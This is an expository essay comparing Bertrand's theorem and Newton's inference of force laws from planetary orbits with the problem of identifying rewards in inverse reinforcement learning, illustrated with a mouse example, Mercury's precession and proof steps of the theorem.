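# Does observing closed trajectories pin down the hidden force law? Bertrand's theorem and identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

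## Inferring a hidden cause from motion or from choices

Bertrand's theorem, proved by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1873, is a result in classical mechanics about bodies pulled towards a fixed point. If every orbit that stays within a finite distance also closes on itself, the pull either weakens with the square of the distance or grows in proportion to the distance. In inverse reinforcement learning, a field of machine learning, researchers try to infer an agent's goals, expressed as a numerical reward, from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or software.

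Inferring the force on a planet from its motion is like inferring an agent's reward from its choices, in that several causes may fit what is observed. Bertrand narrowed the possible force laws to two using only the fact that all the orbits close. Whether observed choices can narrow down a reward in the same way depends on details that require some vocabulary from each field to explain.

### Forces and orbits

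A planet's position is its location relative to a reference point, and its velocity is its speed and direction. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, gives the rate at which a force changes the velocity. Anyone who knows the force everywhere and the planet's position and velocity at one moment can calculate the rest of its path.

A central force points towards or away from one fixed point, the force centre, and its strength depends only on the distance r from that point. The Sun's pull on a planet is nearly central, because the Sun is so much heavier that it hardly moves. Physicists often describe such a force by its potential U(r), an energy whose negative slope gives the force, F(r) = −dU/dr.

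A body moving under a central force has constant energy and constant angular momentum. Its energy is its kinetic energy plus the potential. Its angular momentum is its mass times its distance from the centre times the part of its velocity perpendicular to the line to the centre. A force along that line cannot change this product, so the body moves round the centre faster when it is closer in. For a given potential, energy and angular momentum largely determine the size and shape of the orbit.

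A bound orbit stays within a finite distance of the centre. A closed orbit also returns to its starting position and velocity, and then repeats. Whether a non-circular bound orbit closes depends on its apsidal angle, the angle the body sweeps between a point of closest approach and the next farthest point. The orbit closes exactly when this angle is p/q times 180 degrees, with p and q whole numbers (Grandati, Bérard and Ménas, 2018, *Inverse problem and Bertrand's theorem*). The body then swings in and out q times while it goes round the centre p times. With any other angle, the path never repeats and eventually passes arbitrarily close to every point of the ring between its nearest and farthest distances. Grandati, Bérard and Ménas call such a path a rosette.

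A single planet under Newton's gravity has an apsidal angle of 180 degrees. It goes in and out once per turn and traces the same ellipse for ever. The star S2, which circles the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way every 16 years, does something else. ESO (2020), the European Southern Observatory, announced after 27 years of observations that the star's closest point shifts with each turn, so that the path looks like a rosette. Abuter, Amorim and Bauböck (2020), in *Detection of the Schwarzschild precession in the orbit of the star S2*, with the rest of the GRAVITY Collaboration, put the shift at about 12 arcminutes per orbit, a fifth of a degree. (The cause is general relativity, which is not a central force in the strict sense above, but the geometry is the same.)

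S2's apsidal angle is therefore about 180.1 degrees. If it were exactly 180.1, a rational multiple of 180, the path would close after 1,800 turns, or some 29,000 years. A difference in the tenth decimal place could keep it from ever closing. No telescope can distinguish these two cases, so astronomers can't establish exact closure by observation and can report only whether an orbit seems to close after one or a few turns.

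We also can't infer much about the force from one closed orbit. *Closed, spirograph-like orbits in power law central potentials* (2010) covers forces that vary as some power of the distance. Except under the two laws Bertrand singled out, most bound orbits don't close, but circular ones do, and so do others at certain isolated combinations of energy and angular momentum.

### Rewards and choices

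Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward by acting. In a small example, a mouse has two chambers, a nest and a pantry, and in either one it can stay or cross to the other. The environment consists of the states (the two chambers), the available actions (stay and cross) and the rule by which actions change the state. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. One policy for the mouse is to cross from the nest and stay in the pantry.

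The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Suppose that staying in the nest gives a reward of 0, crossing in either direction gives −1 for the effort, and staying in the pantry gives 1 for the food. The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, food one step away counts for 0.9 and food two steps away for 0.81.

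The value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward under a given policy. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that stays in the pantry for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Crossing from the nest gives a reward of −1 and puts the mouse in the pantry one step later, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Staying in the nest for ever has a value of 0, so the mouse does better to cross. With γ = 0.4, the pantry's value is only about 1.67 and the value of crossing is about −0.33, so the mouse does better to stay in the nest, even though its reward function is the same.

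Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. In the inverse problem, an observer who knows the chambers watches the mouse cross and settle in the pantry, and tries to infer the four numbers that define its reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, first stated this problem formally and noted that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour.

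### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that in imitation learning, where the aim is a machine that does what the demonstrator did, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the machine learn. Someone who wants to understand the demonstrator needs the real ones. Ng and Russell had both uses in mind: acquiring skilled behaviour and discovering what a natural system is optimising. They called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

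Transferability matters when the environment changes. Suppose the door out of the nest starts to jam nine times in ten, and each push costs the mouse 1 whether or not the door opens. A copy of the old policy keeps pushing. Someone who knows the reward and the discount factor (0.9 again) can calculate that pushing is now worth about −0.5, against 0 for staying put, and predict that the mouse will stop pushing.

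Economists call this the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policies do, so a pattern fitted to past behaviour predicts the effects of a reform poorly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite this as the reason to seek the specific reward an agent faces rather than any reward that fits. Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Danish example. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom varied the rate, so past data offered little evidence of what a cut would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue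 and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

The same survey describes work at Google Maps, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. Researchers there inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used those preferences to recommend routes, improving global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. For recommending routes, a good substitute for the true preferences may well be enough.

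AI safety researchers want more from inverse reinforcement learning. Russell has proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values, which, as Steinhardt and Evans stress, nobody ever observes directly. The hope is that systems much more powerful than any person would act on what people want. More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI systems themselves. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats a language model's outputs as demonstrations and tries to reconstruct rewards that could explain them. *IR³* (2026) has a similar aim for models trained on human feedback, and describes the use of inverse reinforcement learning for such after-the-fact audits as limited so far. Like the economist with the car tax, an auditor already has a record of behaviour, in this case on the test, and needs to predict behaviour elsewhere, so a wrong reward that fits the record could mislead badly.

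### What it means for a cause to be identifiable

A hidden cause is identifiable if no two possible causes would produce the same observations, because the observer can then infer the cause from what they see. Mathematicians call the mapping from causes to observations injective when it has this property, and *A general theory of identification* (2020) bases its definition of identifiability on injectivity.

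Observations cannot identify a cause uniquely in the strict sense, because some differences between causes are only differences of notation. If U(r) is a planet's potential, then U(r) + 5 has the same slope everywhere and describes the same force. The path doesn't determine the planet's mass either, since twice the force on twice the mass gives the same path. Similarly, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to it in every state, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. For example, the same behaviour is optimal whether four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

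So the useful notion is identifiability up to a stated set of changes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) puts it formally. Let f be the rule that turns a reward R into a policy, and let T be a set of ways to alter a reward. Then f determines R up to T if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when R₂ = t(R₁) for some t in T.

The definition doesn't settle whether the changes in T are harmless, because that depends on what the reward is for. Amin and Singh's changes of unit and background level are harmless in any environment. A change that preserves behaviour only in the current environment may not be harmless, because, as Rawat and Rust warn, two rewards can fit the same choices perfectly and still lead to different predictions once the environment changes.

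Identifiability also does not account for noise. *What can be estimated?* (2019) separates three conditions on an inverse problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer. Identifiability means only uniqueness. S2 shows that a unique solution can still be very unstable, since an error far too small to measure decides whether its orbit counts as closed.

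### Four questions to put to any claim

A claim that behaviour reveals its cause is incomplete until it comes with answers to four questions.

| Question | For a planet | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does the observer see? | The path with its timing, the shape alone, or only whether it closes | The whole policy, or some sequences of states and actions |
| Over how many cases? | One orbit, or orbits at every energy and angular momentum | One environment or several, one discount factor or several |
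| Which causes does the observer allow? | Say, only central forces, or only powers of the distance | Say, only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action |
| Which rule links cause to behaviour? | Newton's second law | A behavioural model, such as "always takes the best action" |

A trajectory reveals an agent's policy only in the states the agent visits. If a mouse starts in the pantry and stays there, an observer never sees what it would do in the nest, and so learns only half of its policy. Watching for longer helps only if the agent keeps returning to every state. If it does, Cao and colleagues note, an observer can count how often it takes each action in each state, and these frequencies converge to the policy.

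Experimenters can often choose how many cases to observe, although astronomers are limited to the bodies that exist. Amin and Singh point out that a psychologist studying a mouse can try several maze layouts.

The allowed class is the set of causes that the observer is willing to consider, and much of an apparent discovery can come from the choice of this class. Grandati and colleagues give an example from mechanics. If we know how the apsidal angle varies with energy at one fixed angular momentum, infinitely many potentials still fit in general. Identifying a single potential requires a further restriction, for instance that it be symmetric in a suitable variable.

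The behavioural model is the assumed rule that turns a reward into a policy. If that rule is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong even when the data are perfect. If the mouse does not know there is food next door, it stays in the nest, and an observer who assumes the mouse knows about the food will conclude that it does not care for food.

### Where the comparison is loose

The force on a planet determines its acceleration at that moment, so an observer with a timed record of the path can calculate the force per unit mass at each point without knowing where the planet will go next. A choice, however, can depend on future rewards as well as immediate ones. The mouse leaves the nest despite an immediate penalty for crossing because of what it will get later, and an observer who sees only the crossing cannot tell whether the mouse wants to reach the pantry or enjoys the crossing itself. Cao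 and colleagues regard separating immediate from future reward as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

The two problems also start from different kinds of evidence. Closure is a single yes-or-no fact about an orbit, whereas a policy specifies what the agent would do in every state, including states it may never reach. The closest equivalent to a policy in mechanics would be a list of the planet's accelerations at every position, which would give the force law directly, without Bertrand's theorem. The theorem uses much less information about each orbit, but compensates by assuming that every bound orbit the force allows is closed. The counterpart for agents would be a single trait of behaviour that held across many environments, but most work on inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from everything the agent would do in one environment.

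The two cases probably differ most on the fourth question. Newton could state the link between cause and motion for planets in advance, as a short equation. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most methods use a simple formula instead, usually some version of "does the best thing, with occasional mistakes", and what people do differs measurably from the behaviour such formulas generate.

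## What Newton could infer from planetary orbits

Newton, in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* (1687), set out to find the force on the planets from the way they move. His second law of motion supplied the link, and the German astronomer Johannes Kepler had already described the motion. Kepler had found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of a planet's period grows as the cube of its average distance from the Sun. (An ellipse is a circle squashed in one direction. Its two foci lie on the long axis, equally far from the middle.)

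### How the shape of an orbit gives the force

Let r be the planet's distance from the force centre, θ the direction of the line joining them, and g(r) the inward pull per unit of the planet's mass. Newton's second law then splits into a part along the line and a part across it:

d²r/dt² − r(dθ/dt)² = −g(r)

r² dθ/dt = h, a constant.

In the first equation, r(dθ/dt)² is the inward acceleration a body needs to keep turning at a constant distance. The second equation is the conservation of angular momentum, where h is the angular momentum per unit mass. The line sweeps out an area of h/2 each second, so Kepler's equal areas follow from any central force, not just an inverse-square one, as Samboy and Gallant (2024) point out in *A Modern Interpretation of Newton's Theorem of Revolving Orbits*.

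To get the shape of the orbit we have to eliminate time. Write u for 1/r. The second equation becomes dθ/dt = hu², which converts a rate per second into a rate per unit of angle. The speed towards or away from the centre, dr/dt, becomes −h du/dθ, and its rate of change becomes −h²u² d²u/dθ². Putting these into the first equation gives

g(r) = h²u² (u + d²u/dθ²).

Textbooks often leave this equation unnamed, but Alvarez-Perez (2025), in *The equation of Binet in classical and relativistic orbital mechanics*, calls it Binet's equation, after the French mathematician Jacques Binet. The bracket depends only on the shape of the orbit as seen from the force centre, so anyone who knows the curve and the centre can calculate how the force varies along the orbit. The constant h sets the overall strength of the force, and measuring it requires timing the motion.

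Newton worked with geometry instead. In a short time, a planet falls a small distance from its straight path towards the centre. The fall is proportional to the force and to the square of the time, and the time is proportional to the area swept out, so the force is proportional to the fall divided by the square of the area. Applying this to an ellipse is hard. Nauenberg (2018), in *A simple derivation of the two force laws for elliptic orbits*, notes that the argument takes up eleven pages of one modern guide to the *Principia* and that the physicist Richard Feynman couldn't follow it.

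### One ellipse, two forces

Binet's equation shortens the work. Seen from a focus, an ellipse has the equation u = (1 + e cos θ)/k, where k is a fixed length and e, the eccentricity, runs from 0 for a circle towards 1 for a long thin ellipse. Differentiating twice gives d²u/dθ² = −(e cos θ)/k. The cosines cancel, the bracket equals 1/k everywhere on the orbit, and

g(r) = h²/(kr²).

The force is inverse-square, which is Newton's Proposition XI.

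Now put the force centre at the middle of the ellipse. If half the long axis is a and half the short axis is b, the equation of the curve is u² = cos²θ/a² + sin²θ/b². The same steps take more algebra and give a bracket of r³/(a²b²), so

g(r) = h²r/(a²b²).

This time the force is proportional to the distance, as in Proposition X. Other curves and force centres give different laws. In Proposition VII, Newton treats a circle with the force centre on its rim. If the circle has diameter D, then u = 1/(D cos θ) and the force is 2h²D²/r⁵, an inverse fifth-power law.

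Take an ellipse with half-axes of 5 and 4. Its foci lie 3 from the middle, because 5² − 4² = 3².

| | Force centre at a focus | Force centre at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest and farthest distances | 2 and 8 | 4 and 5 |
| Force | Falls as 1/r² | Grows as r |
| Force at nearest to force at farthest | 16 to 1 | 4 to 5 |
| Speed at nearest to speed at farthest | 4 to 1 | 5 to 4 |
| Apsidal angle | 180 degrees | 90 degrees |

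### What the shape leaves open

An observer who knows only the shape of the orbit can't tell which column of the table applies, but one who also knows when the planet was at each point can. If the force centre is at a focus, the planet moves four times as fast at one end of the long axis as at the other, whereas if it is at the middle of the ellipse, the speeds at the two ends are equal.

The equal-area rule turns this into a general test. Newton's Proposition I shows that a central force produces equal areas. He imagined the steady pull as a series of sudden tugs, with the body moving in a straight line between them. Without a tug, the next triangle swept out from the centre would have the same base and height, and therefore the same area, as the last. The tug shifts the triangle's far corner parallel to the side joining the body to the centre, which leaves the area unchanged.

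Proposition II is the converse. If the areas about some point are equal, the force is directed at that point. An observer needs this proposition, and Curiel (2018), in *Framework Confirmation by Newtonian Abduction*, stresses that Newton relied on it for the planets. Newton deduced the direction of the pull from Kepler's areas, rather than assuming a pull towards the Sun and checking that equal areas followed.

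Even with the centre known, a circular orbit around it gives the force at only one radius. Since u is constant, Binet's equation reduces to g = h²/r³ at that radius. This is not an inverse-cube law, because a circle of another size can have a different h. *Simple calculation of the Moon apsides motion* (2023) notes that any attractive central force allows a circular orbit at any radius if the body has the right speed.

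Newton could still infer the force law from circular orbits by comparing planets, as *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg, 2015) sets out. A body on a circle of radius r with period T accelerates inwards at 4π²r/T². By Kepler's third law, a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to orbit, so its acceleration is 4/64, or 1/16, as large. This again gives an inverse-square law, but only by assuming that the Sun pulls all the planets according to the same rule, which the argument from a single ellipse does not need.

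A single eccentric orbit gives the force only over the range of distances that the planet passes through. With the force centre at a focus of the ellipse above, that range is 2 to 8. An otherwise identical force that vanished beyond 8 or became repulsive inside 2 would produce exactly the same orbit. To say that the law holds everywhere, we have to add other orbits or assume that the formula continues outside this range.

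### From the force back to the orbit

In Proposition XI, Newton derives the force from the orbit. The converse is that an inverse-square attraction makes every body follow a conic section, which is an ellipse or, if the body escapes, a parabola or hyperbola. The two are easy to confuse, and Newton's contemporaries used "inverse problem" for the step from force to orbit, the opposite of what scientists mean by it today.

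The astronomer Edmond Halley visited Newton in 1684 and asked what curve the planets would follow if the Sun's attraction were inverse-square. Newton replied at once that it was an ellipse. As Nauenberg recounts, the proof Newton eventually sent him went in the other direction, showing that an elliptical orbit about a focus requires an inverse-square force. That proof is enough to infer the force from an observed ellipse. Going from force to orbit, as Halley had asked, matters for prediction because it covers bodies that nobody has yet observed.

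Newton stated the converse without proof in the first edition of the *Principia*. The Swiss mathematicians Jacob Hermann and Johann Bernoulli published proofs in 1710, and Newton added a brief argument in the 1713 edition. He reasoned that for any starting position and velocity, we can draw a conic with its focus at the force centre that matches the body's direction and the curvature of its path. A body following that conic would be under an inverse-square force, and since the same starting position and velocity under the same force can't lead to two different paths, the body must follow the conic.

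Historians still disagree about whether this counts as a proof. Robert Weinstock argued in 1982 that Newton's proof of the converse was a myth. Others replied that the argument becomes convincing once someone fills a minor gap, and Weinstock renewed his criticism in *Newton's Principia and inverse-square orbits* (1992). Guicciardini's *Lost in translation* leaves open the separate question of whether Newton could have found the orbit by calculus, but shows that a method Newton explained to a colleague in 1694 leads, for inverse-square forces, to an integral he knew how to do.

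The result itself is not in doubt. If the Sun's mass is M and G is the gravitational constant, the pull is g = GMu², and Binet's equation becomes

d²u/dθ² + u = GM/h².

Its only solutions have the form u = (GM/h²)(1 + e cos(θ − θ₀)), and these are the conics.

### Orbits that are almost circles

Newton had another route to the force, which uses the apsidal angle and does not need the exact shape of the orbit. Suppose a planet moves almost in a circle of radius r₀, so that u differs from 1/r₀ by a small amount x. We can rearrange Binet's equation as

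d²u/dθ² + u = g/(h²u²).

On the exact circle, both sides equal 1/r₀. When u rises by x, the distance falls by about r₀²x, which changes g, and the factor 1/u² falls as well. Together these change the right-hand side by −(s + 2)x, where s = r₀g′(r₀)/g(r₀) and g′ is the slope of g. The number s measures how steeply the force varies near the orbit: if the distance grows by 1 per cent, the force changes by about s per cent. Collecting terms gives

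d²x/dθ² + (3 + s)x = 0.

This is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring, with angle in place of time. The planet goes from nearest to farthest in half a bounce, so

apsidal angle = 180°/√(3 + s).

If s is −3 or lower, there is no bounce, and a small push sends the planet drifting away from its circle.

For a force that varies as the power n of the distance, s equals n at every radius, and Proposition XLV gives the angle as 180°/√(3 + n). Newton begins with a constant force, for which n = 0, and gets 103 degrees, 55 minutes and 23 seconds. A force proportional to distance gives 90 degrees and an inverse-square force gives 180, which agrees with the table above. The exponent can therefore be calculated from a measured angle, using n = (180°/angle)² − 3. Bertrand obtained the same relation in 1873 as a step towards finding which forces close every orbit (translated in Santos, Soares and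 Tort, 2018, *An English translation of Bertrand's theorem*).

Newton reached this result by imagining an orbit that keeps its shape while rotating about the force centre. Propositions XLIII and XLIV show that this requires an extra force that varies as the inverse cube of the distance. In modern terms, as Samboy and Gallant show, multiplying every angle by a factor α requires an extra inward pull of h²(α² − 1)/r³, where h is the value for the original orbit. Near a circle, an inverse-square force plus an inverse-cube force can match both the strength and the slope of any other central force. Newton could therefore treat every nearly circular orbit as a rotating ellipse and calculate how fast it rotates.

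The extra inverse-cube force changes the planet's direction at each moment but not its distance. An observer who could measure only a body's distance could therefore never rule out such a force, because a faster turning motion would completely hide its effect on the distance.

### Why nearly fixed apsides point to an inverse square

A planet's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, returns to almost the same direction on every orbit. The apsidal angle must therefore be very close to 180 degrees, and the exponent n very close to −2. Nauenberg considers this Newton's best proof of the inverse-square law, because the effect of even a small departure would build up over the centuries. If n were −2.01, the apsidal angle would be 180.9 degrees, and the Earth's perihelion would advance by 1.8 degrees a year, or halfway round the Sun in a century. Astronomers would almost certainly have noticed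 that, even though a single orbit would look much like an ellipse.

The formula is exact only in the limit of a circle, but Castelli (2015), in *The monotonicity of the apsidal angle in power-law potential systems*, points out that Newton applied it to Mercury and to Halley's comet, whose orbits are far from circular. This causes no error for an inverse-square force, because the angle is 180 degrees at any eccentricity. For most other powers the angle depends on the eccentricity. Castelli proved that no orbit, whatever its eccentricity, keeps its perihelion fixed under any power between direct proportion and the inverse square, because the angle is below 180 degrees for nearly circular orbits and falls steadily as they become more eccentric.

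The planets' pulls on one another also shift their perihelia, so the test applies to the motion that remains after astronomers subtract the calculated effects of all the other bodies. Curiel describes how the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier did this in the 1840s with better data than Newton's and found that every planet except Mercury had a closed orbit, within observational error.

The Moon shows how this subtraction can go wrong. The Sun disturbs the Moon's orbit, making its farthest point from the Earth circle the Earth in a little less than nine years. Newton's approximation in Proposition XLV gave only half the observed rate. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut found the same shortfall, with a calculated period of about 19 years, and so did Leonhard Euler. Both concluded that the inverse-square law was not exact, and Clairaut proposed an additional force that fell as the fourth power of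 the distance. In 1749 he carried his calculation of the Sun's effect to higher order, and the discrepancy disappeared. According to Nauenberg, Euler then considered the inverse-square law secure for the first time. The observations had been sound, but Clairaut and Euler had inferred a wrong force because they had made an error in working out what the inverse-square law implied.

### Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds

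Mercury's discrepancy was far smaller than the Moon's, and better calculation did not remove it. Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's perihelion was advancing by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Simon Newcomb later revised the figure to 43 arcseconds.

By 1894, none of the available explanations for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had held up. Asaph Hall reviewed them in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*. Several observers had reported a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody had confirmed one, and such a planet would also have disturbed its neighbours. A bulge at the Sun's equator might have explained the anomaly, but observations showed that the Sun was almost exactly spherical. Hall suggested that the force might not be quite inverse-square.

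Newton's rule gives the exponent Hall needed. Mercury makes about 415 orbits a century, so 43 arcseconds a century is 0.104 arcseconds an orbit. A full turn is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so the excess is about 8 parts in 100 million. The apsidal angle must exceed 180 degrees by the same fraction. If the force falls as the power 2 + δ of the distance, the angle is 180°/√(1 − δ), or about 180° × (1 + δ/2) when δ is small. So δ is about 0.00000016, which gives the exponent Hall published, 2.00000016.

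As Castelli notes, he had applied a formula for nearly circular orbits to Mercury, which had the most eccentric orbit of the planets then known. But the error is small. For forces close to inverse-square, the correction multiplies δ/2 by roughly 1 + e²/4. Mercury's eccentricity is about 0.21, so the correction changes δ by about 1 per cent.

Hall also checked that his law left the tilt of Mercury's orbit unchanged and altered its period too little to contradict the observations. ThatsMaths' *Mercury's Mercurial Orbit* (2022) says the change would also have had little effect on the other planets, but calls it ad hoc because it explained nothing else.

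The Moon's motion ruled out Hall's law. The law adds the same 0.1 arcseconds per turn to the advance of the apsides in every nearly circular orbit, whatever its size. The Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its apsides should have advanced by nearly 140 extra arcseconds in that time. By 1904 the mathematician Ernest Brown had worked out the Moon's motion precisely enough to test this. Curiel reports that Brown's analysis left room for a δ of less than 0.00000004, but Mercury's orbit required four times that.

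The second law of motion would have allowed different exponents for Mercury and the Moon, and the same method would have supplied an exponent for each planet and comet. Curiel argues that Newton's rules of reasoning count against this, especially the rule that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. On this view, using separate exponents would have meant giving up Newton's theory of gravity. It is hard to disagree, because if every body had its own free exponent, no observed motion of a perihelion could contradict the theory.

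### The explanation outside the allowed class

Albert Einstein explained the 43 arcseconds in 1915 with general relativity, which replaces the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. In this theory Binet's equation has one more term, which Alvarez-Perez derives. For a planet circling the Sun, and leaving aside the negligible effect of the cosmological constant, it reads

d²u/dθ² + u = GM/h² + (3GM/c²)u²,

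where c is the speed of light. The method that gave Newton's rule works here too. For a nearly circular orbit, the apsidal angle exceeds 180 degrees by a fraction of about 3GM/(c²r₀). For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres, and for Mercury r₀ is about 55.5 million kilometres. The fraction comes to 8 parts in 100 million, the amount Hall had chosen his exponent to produce. Einstein had no number to adjust.

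The fraction also shrinks with distance from the Sun and grows with the mass of the central body, whereas under Hall's law it is the same everywhere. To explain the precession of the star S2 by changing the exponent, we would need a δ of about 0.001, thousands of times the value for Mercury.

If we treat the new term as a force, it is an extra attraction of 3GMh²/(c²r⁴), an inverse fourth power like the one Clairaut proposed and later withdrew. Its strength depends on h, so two planets passing through the same point with different angular momenta would need different forces there. No function of distance alone can give the right force for all orbits, so general relativity is outside the class of central forces that Newton and Hall were considering. An observer with a single orbit could not detect this, because h is constant along it and a force that depends only on distance reproduces its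 shape exactly.

Within that class, a small error in the measured precession changes the inferred exponent only slightly, though it can overturn a conclusion about whether the orbit closes exactly. For Mercury, an error of one arcsecond a century changes the exponent by about 4 parts in a billion. Curiel regards this as the great strength of Newton's method. Given the laws of motion, each rate of precession corresponds to one amount of departure from an inverse-square force, so astronomers could estimate how wrong the law might be as well as check that it fitted. Inferring rewards can be much less stable if the assumed link between reward and behaviour is slightly wrong.

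But the "if and only if" holds only within the allowed class. Hall's formula would have produced an exponent for almost any slow precession, whatever its cause, and nothing about the value 2.00000016 indicates that the cause was curved space-time. The exponent was shown to be wrong only when it was tested on a second body, the Moon, which was supposed to obey the same law. Even that test did not indicate what should replace it.

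## Bertrand's theorem: which forces close every orbit

Newton and Hall both inferred a force from a measured apsidal angle, but Bertrand needed no measurement. In a short paper he presented to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 20 October 1873, he asked which attractions make a body follow a closed curve from any starting position and in any direction, provided it starts too slowly to escape.

Bertrand wrote that every law of attraction allows closed orbits, but only the law of nature "imposes" them, in the translation by Santos and colleagues. (He had already excluded a force proportional to distance by assuming that the attraction vanishes at infinity.) A single closed orbit rules out very little, even if it has an unusual shape. *Why Cassini's Oval Could Not Replace Kepler's Ellipse?* (2026) points out that Bertrand's theorem does not exclude a force that produces one given oval of the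 kind the astronomer Giovanni Cassini considered for the planets. The theorem is powerful because it requires every orbit to close. Most forces that close an orbit at one energy fail to close it at a slightly different energy, and only two forces close orbits at every energy.

### The exact statement

*A proof of Bertrand's theorem using the theory of isochronous potentials* (Ortega and Rojas, 2018) proves the theorem under the weakest assumptions. It considers central forces that are continuously differentiable functions of the distance r and attractive at one or more distances. If every orbit close enough to a circular one is closed, then the force is attractive at every distance, with strength kr or k/r² for some positive constant k. Earlier proofs assumed much smoother forces.

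Conversely, an inverse-square attraction and a pull proportional to distance both close every bound orbit. Newton's successors proved that the first makes every bound orbit an ellipse. The second acts on the body's two coordinates like two separate springs of equal stiffness, so both coordinates return to their starting values after the same time.

The usual short version of the theorem, "every bound orbit closes", has an exception under an inverse-square force. A body released from rest falls straight into the force centre, where the force becomes infinite, so its path ends there. *Isochrony in 3D radial potentials* (2018) notes that Bertrand's proof does not mention such collisions, and restricts the theorem to non-circular orbits that stay away from the centre.

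If the force falls off faster than the inverse cube of the distance, the only bound orbits that avoid the centre are circles. These all close, so an inverse fifth-power force would meet the condition with no non-circular orbits to test. Ortega and Rojas's wording avoids this problem because, under such a force, a body slightly disturbed from its circle falls inwards or flies off, so the orbits near the circle do not repeat.

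### The apsidal angle must be constant

The proof starts with how the apsidal angle varies with the body's energy and angular momentum. A small change in either changes the angle only slightly. If every orbit closes, the angle must always be a rational multiple of 180 degrees.

Suppose the angle were 60 degrees for one orbit and 61 for another. If we gradually changed the energy and angular momentum from the first orbit's values to the second's, the angle would take every value in between. One of those values is 180°/√8.8, about 60.7 degrees. This is not a rational multiple of 180 degrees, so an orbit with that angle would never close. If every orbit closes, then, the angle must be the same for all of them. Bertrand argued similarly that if the angle varied, an infinitely small change in the launch would make the orbit's number of symmetry axes jump.

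This argument assumes that any orbit can be changed gradually into any other. A force might instead allow two circular orbits of different sizes with the same angular momentum, each surrounded by its own family of orbits, and the two families might have different apsidal angles. Ortega and Rojas prove that this can't happen if all the orbits near circles close. If there were two such circles, some orbit would typically wind ever closer to one of them without repeating.

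The apsidal angle must also be independent of both energy and angular momentum. Santos, Soares and Tort (2008), in *The determination of the apsidal angles and Bertrand's theorem*, found three families of potentials for which the angle does not depend on energy. One gives an inverse-square force plus an inverse-cube force, which Newton used for his rotating ellipses. All its bound orbits with the same angular momentum have the same apsidal angle, but the angle changes with angular momentum, so most of the orbits do not close.

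### Only powers of the distance remain

Newton's rule for nearly circular orbits gives an apsidal angle of 180°/√(3 + s), where s = r g′(r)/g(r) measures how steeply the inward pull g varies with distance. If the angle is the same for circles of every size, then s is the same at every distance, and the only pulls with that property are

g(r) = kr^s.

So the force is a single power of the distance. Chin (2014) points out in *A truly elementary proof of Bertrand's theorem* that a sum of different powers fails. For example, if a little linear attraction is added to an inverse-square attraction, s changes from close to −2 near the centre to close to 1 far away.

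It is convenient to switch from the force to the potential. If the potential varies as r^ν, the force varies as r^(ν−1), so s = ν − 1 and

apsidal angle near a circle = 180°/√(2 + ν).

Since s must be greater than −3, ν must be greater than −2. When ν = 0, the force varies as 1/r and the potential is the logarithm of r. The angle is then 180°/√2, about 127.3 degrees. Since √2 is irrational, the logarithmic potential is ruled out.

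Infinitely many powers remain, because the angle is a rational multiple of 180 degrees whenever √(2 + ν) is rational. For example, ν = 1/4 gives 120 degrees, ν = 7 gives 60 and ν = 14 gives 45.

### Comparing circles with very long orbits

The angle must be the same for every orbit, so in the third step we can calculate it for the easiest orbits and compare the result with the near-circular value. Bertrand chose orbits whose farthest point recedes to infinity. Chin does the same but avoids Bertrand's integrals.

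Let E be the body's energy and U its potential, both per unit of mass. As before, u is 1/r and h is the angular momentum per unit mass. Conservation of energy then reads

(du/dθ)² + u² = 2(E − U)/h².

When ν is positive, the potential rises without limit, so no body can escape, however large its energy. As E grows with h fixed, the potential becomes negligible compared with E except when the body is very far out. The right-hand side is then constant over nearly the whole orbit, and the solution is u = A cos θ for some constant A, which is a straight line. The body moves so fast that the force hardly bends its path until the body is far away, where the force turns it back. Seen from the centre, a straight line covers 90 degrees between its nearest point and infinity, so the apsidal angle tends to 90 degrees for every positive ν. The angle near a circle is also 90 degrees only if √(2 + ν) =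 2, which gives ν = 2, a force proportional to distance.

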